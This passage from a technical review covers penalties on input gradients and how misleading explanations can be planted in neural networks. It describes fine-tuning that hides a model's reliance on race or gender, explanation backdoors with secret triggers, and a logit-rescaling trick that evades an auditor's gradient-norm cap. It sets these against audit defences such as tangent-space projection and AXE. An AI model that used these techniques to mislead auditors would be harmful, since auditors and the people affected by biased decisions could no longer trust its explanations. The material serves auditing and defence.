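| Jacobian penalty, one random direction | 1.3 to 2 | Hoffman and colleagues |
| Finite-difference penalty, ImageNet | 1.5 to 1.7 | Finlay and Oberman |
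| Double backpropagation, per batch | 2.5 | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
| Double backpropagation, Imagenette | About 4 | Mehrpanah and colleagues |
| Adversarial training, three steps | 3.9 | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
| Adversarial training, seven steps | 5 to 6 | Finlay and Oberman |

The two figures for double backpropagation may differ because the Imagenette runs stopped at a set training loss. A method that needs more steps to reach that loss takes longer overall, even if each step takes the same time.

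### When a penalty raises accuracy

Penalties help most when many different functions fit the training data. In the MNIST experiments of Sokolić and colleagues, for example, the gain was largest with few training images. The 7-point gain on Imagenette also came from networks trained from scratch on a small dataset.

A penalty can also make a network generalise sooner. In a pattern called grokking, a network fits its training data quickly but does well on test data only much later. Walker and colleagues trained networks with a moderate Jacobian penalty on several tasks that show this pattern, and counted the epochs until the networks generalised.

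| Task | Epochs without penalty | Epochs with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,024 images, cross-entropy | 2,070 | 329 |
| MNIST, 1,024 images, squared error | 7,630 | 1,170 |
| Parity of three bits out of 40 | 2,000 | 101 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 166 |
| XOR with many irrelevant inputs | 148 | 97 |

If the penalty doubles the time per epoch, training still finishes much sooner on the first three tasks but later on the last two. The MNIST networks started with weights four times their usual size, which leaves an unusually large random gradient in directions the data do not determine. The penalty removes that gradient directly, while weight decay removes it slowly. The penalty probably helps less when networks start with ordinary weights.

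With plenty of data, ordinary training already finds features that generalise, and a strong penalty suppresses some of them. This happened on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 at excessive levels of robustness. A penalty restricted to marked features can also suppress useful features, and on the skin-lesion images it lowered average accuracy by more than 9 points. The ImageNet penalty was strong because it was meant to make the network robust, so those results don't show how much accuracy would be lost with a penalty just strong enough to remove the off-manifold gradient.

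### Gradients close to zero

Walker and colleagues also explain why pushing the whole Jacobian to zero should harm a classifier. Near an input x the network computes Jx + b. If J is zero, the lead of the correct class over another class comes entirely from the offset b. Weight decay keeps the length of b below some limit B, so the lead can't exceed √2·B. To achieve a larger lead m, the gradients of the two classes' logits must differ by at least

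(m − √2·B) / ‖x‖.

With B = 1, an input of length 10 and a required lead of 5, this is 0.36. A penalty that pushes the difference below 0.36 must reduce the lead.

Walker and colleagues tested the argument on 1,000 MNIST images, combining the Jacobian penalty with weight decay and adversarial training. The Jacobian norm grew during training when the penalties were weak. Only strong penalties brought it to zero, and accuracy then fell severely on both unaltered and attacked images.

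A zero gradient at the training points doesn't always ruin accuracy. The two-unit step network from the section on irrelevant features stays accurate by having a steep slope between the classes, which requires large weights. Weight decay discourages that solution, so the harm comes from combining the two penalties. Without weight decay, a strong Jacobian penalty might instead move the steep slopes to places where the penalty isn't applied.

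### Missing measurements

These studies do not establish how much accuracy a large pretrained model would lose, or how much more computation it would need, if it were trained to give stable explanations. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained only from scratch, and they list larger datasets and pretrained transformers as future work. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a pretrained network on ImageNet but did not test its explanations against attack. Fel and colleagues used language models that were much larger, but their penalty applied to one internal concept at a time rather than to the input gradient.

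None of the studies reports all three of accuracy, off-manifold gradient size and explanation stability for the same trained networks. Srinivas and colleagues measured accuracy and off-manifold sensitivity on CIFAR-10, while Mehrpanah and colleagues measured accuracy and explanation stability. The size of the off-manifold gradient can't be inferred from stability, because every value of b in the toy model gives an equally stable explanation. The large learning rate's low score on Imagenette is therefore compatible with a large off-manifold gradient. Measuring that gradient would require only an estimate of the data manifold, since the networks are already trained.

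## Whether someone who controls training can still plant a misleading explanation

A penalty restricts a network's gradient only while the person training the network applies it. How well it protects an explanation therefore depends on who wants to change the explanation and what they control. An outsider may alter the inputs to an honestly trained model, or fine-tune the model after its release. A dishonest developer may submit a manipulated model to an auditor.

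### An honest developer and altered inputs

When the developer controls training and attackers can change only the inputs, the developer can make the network's explanations harder to change by using curvature penalties, smooth activations or stability training. A gradient penalty often helps too. But none of these methods guarantees that a stronger attack will fail.

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) added such a proof in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*. They used interval bound propagation to compute a range for every entry of the gradient over all inputs within a given distance, and trained the network to make these ranges narrow.

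In one test on census data, an attack made small changes to a person's record to push gender into the explanation's five highest-scoring features. Networks trained normally or with a gradient penalty were vulnerable, and certified training gave the most robust explanations. On handwritten digits and chest X-rays, all the older penalties gave some protection, and the gradient penalty gave the best guarantees of these. This is probably because this version measured the gradient at randomly shifted inputs and so covered a neighbourhood of each training point.

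Wicker and colleagues also changed training labels to make models discriminate, and the certified models' gradients revealed this bias more clearly than the other models' gradients did. Certified training lowered accuracy by about 3 per cent on chest X-rays, 5 per cent on skin images and 20 per cent on images of blood cells.

### Fine-tuning by someone else

Ordinary fine-tuning does not necessarily undo the effect of a penalty that an honest developer applied. Suppose the data lie in a subspace and the penalty has removed the perpendicular part of every first-layer weight vector. Plain gradient descent on new data from the same subspace leaves that part at zero, so the off-manifold gradient stays at zero even without the penalty. Adam may move the perpendicular part away from zero, and fitting new data that vary in other directions may require changing it.

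Someone who wants to mislead can train for a different gradient. In the toy model with output a·x1 + b·x2, a penalty brings b to zero, but anyone with the weights can set b to 5 without changing any output on real data.

Wicker and colleagues offer a limited guarantee here too. Their method can also compute the range of values the gradient can take when every weight changes by up to a given percentage. On medical images, they certified explanations against weight changes of up to 2.5 per cent. They give no guarantee for larger changes, and note that some network beyond the certified limit will always have a corrupted gradient.

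Small percentage changes can matter when large contributions cancel. If two paths through a network contribute 100 and −99 to a gradient entry, the entry is 1. Changing each contribution by up to 2.5 per cent can move the entry anywhere between about −4 and 6. A gradient penalty does little to prevent this because it acts only on the total. Weight decay and layer-wise penalties discourage the large contributions themselves.

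The allowed change is a percentage of each weight, so the guarantee also assumes that weights of exactly zero stay at zero. In the lending example, the bank hid its model's use of gender by changing the weight on taxes from 0 to −1,000, a change that no percentage limit would cover.

### What model manipulation has achieved

The earliest experiments on planting misleading explanations in neural networks date from 2019. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned an income classifier whose explanations had given high importance to race and sex. Afterwards, the explanations no longer gave them high importance, and accuracy was essentially the same.

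The researchers then manipulated three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The attacks targeted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late layer of the network. One manipulation moved the explanation to the border of the image, whatever the image showed. Another suppressed the pixels that originally scored highest. A third swapped the explanations for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. The table gives the percentage of test images on which each manipulation passed a threshold they set.

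| Manipulation | Explanation | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to the border | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Moved to the border | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Top pixels suppressed | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Top pixels suppressed | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Two classes swapped (average) | Grad-CAM | 35.5 | 81.8 | 2.0 |
| Two classes swapped (average) | LRP | 94.8 | 32.8 | 0.0 |

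Top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across all the manipulations. Hiding the real explanation was easier than planting a specific false one, and the swap failed almost completely on DenseNet121.

Heo, Joo and Moon checked whether one manipulated network had started using different pixels, which would have made its new explanation correct. They removed pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the output fell. With the original network's ranking, the outputs of the original and manipulated networks fell at almost the same rate. With the manipulated network's own ranking, the output fell more slowly than with a random order. The manipulated network was therefore still relying on much the same pixels as the original, and its new explanation was wrong.

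Anders and colleagues planted a picture of the number 42 in the explanations of networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The explanations had a structural similarity to the picture of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The researchers report that accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent, although on CIFAR-10 it fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. A single manipulated network could give misleading explanations under the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, even though their theorem does not cover integrated gradients.

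The evidence is mixed on whether SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, resists manipulation. On ImageNet, Heo, Joo and Moon could change SmoothGrad explanations convincingly only by losing about 10 per cent of top-5 accuracy. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) applied the same kind of manipulation to the input gradients of networks for simpler tasks. This also made the SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM explanations uninterpretable, with no loss of accuracy.

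The toy examples suggest how both results can hold. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 removes the effect of adding 0.01·sin(1000·x2), whose slope keeps changing sign, but not the effect of adding 5·x2, whose slope is the same everywhere. A manipulator who wants to mislead SmoothGrad therefore needs to add a slope that stays consistent over a broad region, which reduces accuracy if real data vary even slightly in that direction. Natural photographs probably vary in more directions than the images in Bhalla and colleagues' simpler tasks.

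Dombrowski and colleagues describe later work that merged a language model with a second network. The second network dominated the gradient explanation, while the merged model's predictions stayed similar to the original's. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) showed that a model can also produce a misleading explanation only when its input contains a secret trigger.

### Manipulation with a defence still switched on

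Model manipulation and gradient penalties both add a term containing the gradient to the training loss. A penalty pulls the gradient towards zero, while manipulation pulls it towards a chosen picture. A developer who can apply a gradient penalty can therefore also manipulate the model, and a dishonest developer can leave the penalty out.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether someone can manipulate a model's explanations when they must keep a gradient penalty in the training loss. In the closest test, Heo, Joo and Moon continued adversarial training while they manipulated a ResNet50. They still moved its Grad-CAM explanations to the border of the image, and the network kept its accuracy on ordinary and attacked images.

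This shows that a model with robust predictions can still produce a misleading Grad-CAM heatmap. It is weaker evidence about input gradients, because Grad-CAM uses gradients at a hidden layer. Adversarial training limits how the output responds to changes in pixels, but many different hidden layers can produce the same response. A penalty on the input gradient would also leave the hidden layers free to vary in this way.

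### Capping the gradient norm

An auditor can't make a dishonest developer apply a penalty but can measure the gradient of the submitted model. Suppose the auditor rejects any model whose gradient norm exceeds C at a real input. The model's outputs on real data determine the tangential gradient, which has norm t. The off-manifold gradient is perpendicular to it, so its norm can be at most √(C² − t²). The planted part can therefore make up a share of the squared norm as large as

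1 − t²/C².

With t = 1, a cap of C = 2 allows a share of 75 per cent. To limit the share to 10 per cent, the auditor needs C = 1/√0.9, or about 1.05.

In the lending example, the manipulator starts from the weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) on gender, income and taxes, and can add any multiple of (0, 0.4, −1) without changing a decision about a real applicant. The tangential gradient has norm t = 0.905. The last column gives the lowest share of the total weight that the manipulator can leave on gender within the cap.

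| Cap as a multiple of t | Largest planted share of the squared norm (%) | Lowest share of weight on gender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88 |
| 1.05 | 9 | 68 |
| 1.5 | 56 | 40 |
| 2 | 75 | 30 |
| 3 | 89 | 21 |
| 10 | 99 | 7 |

At twice t, taxes already have 48 per cent of the weight and look like the most important feature. The cap would still catch the bank's manipulation in the original example, where the gradient norm was 1,077.

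The auditor has to know t because the formula depends only on the ratio of C to t. A cap of 1.05 is strict where t is 1, but where t is 0.1 it lets the planted part make up 99 per cent of the squared norm. It is normal for t to vary this much. In the earlier two-class example, the gradient of the logit difference had a norm of 10, but at a confidence of 0.99 the gradient of the probability had a norm of only 0.099.

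Normalised heatmaps make this worse because most software rescales an explanation before displaying it, so a faint gradient and a strong one look equally vivid. A manipulator can exploit this by dividing all the logits by 10, which keeps every predicted label but makes t ten times smaller. A fixed cap then leaves far more room for a planted gradient, and the rescaled heatmap does not show that anything has shrunk. An auditor who compares probabilities as well as labels would notice the change.

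A tight cap would also reject many honest models. In the digit experiment that measured gradients against a known manifold, the norm of the tangential part was about 0.31 of the gradient's norm in an ordinary network and 0.68 in an adversarially trained one. Accepting the ordinary network would require a cap of about 3.2 times t, which allows a planted share of 90 per cent. Accepting the adversarially trained network would require a cap of about 1.5 times t, which allows 54 per cent. Penalties can therefore help with auditing indirectly, because if honest developers routinely use them to remove most of the off-manifold gradient, an auditor can demand a tighter cap without rejecting their models.

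Even a tight cap at real inputs doesn't limit the gradient between them, where flat steps can hide a model's reliance on a feature.

### Projecting the explanation onto the data manifold

An auditor who knows the tangent space well enough to measure t can remove the off-manifold gradient from the explanation directly. Anders and colleagues proposed this as tangent-space projection. If q_1, …, q_d are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the tangent space at x, the projected explanation is

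ĥ(x) = P·∇g(x), where P = Σ q_i q_iᵀ, with i running from 1 to d.

Any two models that agree everywhere on the data manifold have the same tangential gradient, so their projected explanations are identical. In the lending example, the projected explanation is (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both the original and the manipulated model. Gender has 88 per cent of the weight, so the discrimination is visible again.

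For gradient times input, one projects the gradient onto the tangent space and then multiplies it by the input. Integrated gradients are harder to project, because the path from the baseline leaves the manifold and the points along it may have no tangent space. Anders and colleagues used the tangent space at the input for the whole path, and found that this made the explanations more robust in practice.

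This result limits the claim by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that explanations computed after training cannot certify that a model reasons fairly. They cite Anders and colleagues for a proof that no such method with an axiomatic basis can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones, but the theorem covers only three explanation methods and does not apply to the projected gradient.

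**Estimating the tangent space.** Anders and colleagues used two methods:

- The hyperplane method finds the training examples nearest to x and fits a flat d-dimensional surface through them. For FashionMNIST they used 200 neighbours and 30 dimensions.
- The autoencoder method trains a network to compress and reconstruct the data. It then takes the d directions in which the reconstructed image changes most when the compressed numbers change.

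The hyperplane method needs neighbours that are slight variations of x. In CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbour of a photograph usually shows something else, so Anders and colleagues had to use autoencoders, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They describe the same task for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

Anders and colleagues also tested an adversary who knows about the projection, by training networks specifically to manipulate the projected explanations. These explanations remained considerably more robust than ordinary ones did under a direct attack, even when the researchers more than doubled the weight on the manipulation during training. The result is encouraging, but the same researchers designed both the defence and the attack.

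An adversary still has some room because a manipulated model only has to match the original closely, and close agreement does not fix the tangential gradient. Limiting curvature narrows this gap. Suppose two models' outputs differ by at most δ along a straight stretch of data, and the second derivative of the difference is at most H. If the slopes differ by s at one point, the slope difference keeps its sign for a distance of at least s/H on each side. If the stretch is long enough, the output difference changes by at least s²/H over that distance. It can't change by more than 2δ, so

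s ≤ √(2δH).

With δ = 0.001, the slopes can differ by up to 0.045 when H = 1 and up to 4.5 when H = 10,000. Limiting curvature therefore complements the projection by making the tangential gradient harder to falsify.

The projection works only for outputs that the predictions determine. Adding the same function to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged but can change each logit's tangential gradient, so the auditor should explain a probability or a difference between logits rather than a single logit.

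A dishonest developer may also control the data and the choice of features. If the bank gives the auditor records of male applicants only, gender does not vary in them, so the projection removes it. Duplicated features cause a similar problem. If the bank also records each applicant's title, as 10 for Mr and −10 for Ms, the projection turns a weight of 0.9 on gender into 0.009 on gender and 0.089 on title. With both features on the same scale, each gets 0.45. An auditor should rescale the features, look for duplicates and add up their scores.

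### Checking explanations against real data only

Many tests of an explanation change the features it ranks as important and measure how much the output moves. The changed inputs are often unrealistic, so a manipulator can train the model to behave differently on them. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argued that a test of explanations on the data manifold should not depend on what the model does elsewhere. Their method, AXE, uses only real examples and the model's decisions about them:

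1. For one example, take the n features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the k real examples that are most similar in those features alone.
3. Predict the model's decision for the example from its decisions for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every example. The explanation's score is the share of correct predictions.

In the lending example, the model approves every man and rejects every woman. An explanation that ranks gender first scores 100 per cent because it produces neighbours of the same gender, while one that ranks taxes first produces neighbours of both genders and scores about 50 per cent. AXE would therefore detect the bank's manipulated explanation without computing a gradient or estimating the manifold.

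*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tested AXE on models that discriminated by race or gender. The models did not discriminate on the artificial inputs that two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, use to probe them. In all ten settings, AXE gave its highest score to the explanation that named the protected feature. Those scores ranged from 0.955 to 1, while explanations naming the decoy features scored between 0.68 and 0.77. Of two older tests that change the inputs, one failed in three settings and the other in seven.

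These conditions were favourable because each model used a single feature for its real decisions and the researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand. They also studied only tables of data, where a few features can identify similar examples. A handful of pixels is much less likely to do so in photographs. AXE has no published test on planted gradient maps like those of Anders and colleagues.

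AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the decision, not whether the model uses it. If title always matches gender, explanations that name either one get the same score. The gradients (4, 0) and (0, 4) in the two-pixel example would also score equally. No test that uses only real inputs and the model's outputs can distinguish such cases, because the two features always change together in the data.

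A dishonest provider can also leave the model unchanged and return explanations from a different, fairer-looking model. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that users would need an impractically large number of queries to detect this. An auditor can check whether the substitute matches the real model equally well for different groups of people. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that any imperfect substitute will show some differences, and cites earlier work concluding that detection cannot eliminate such deception in general.
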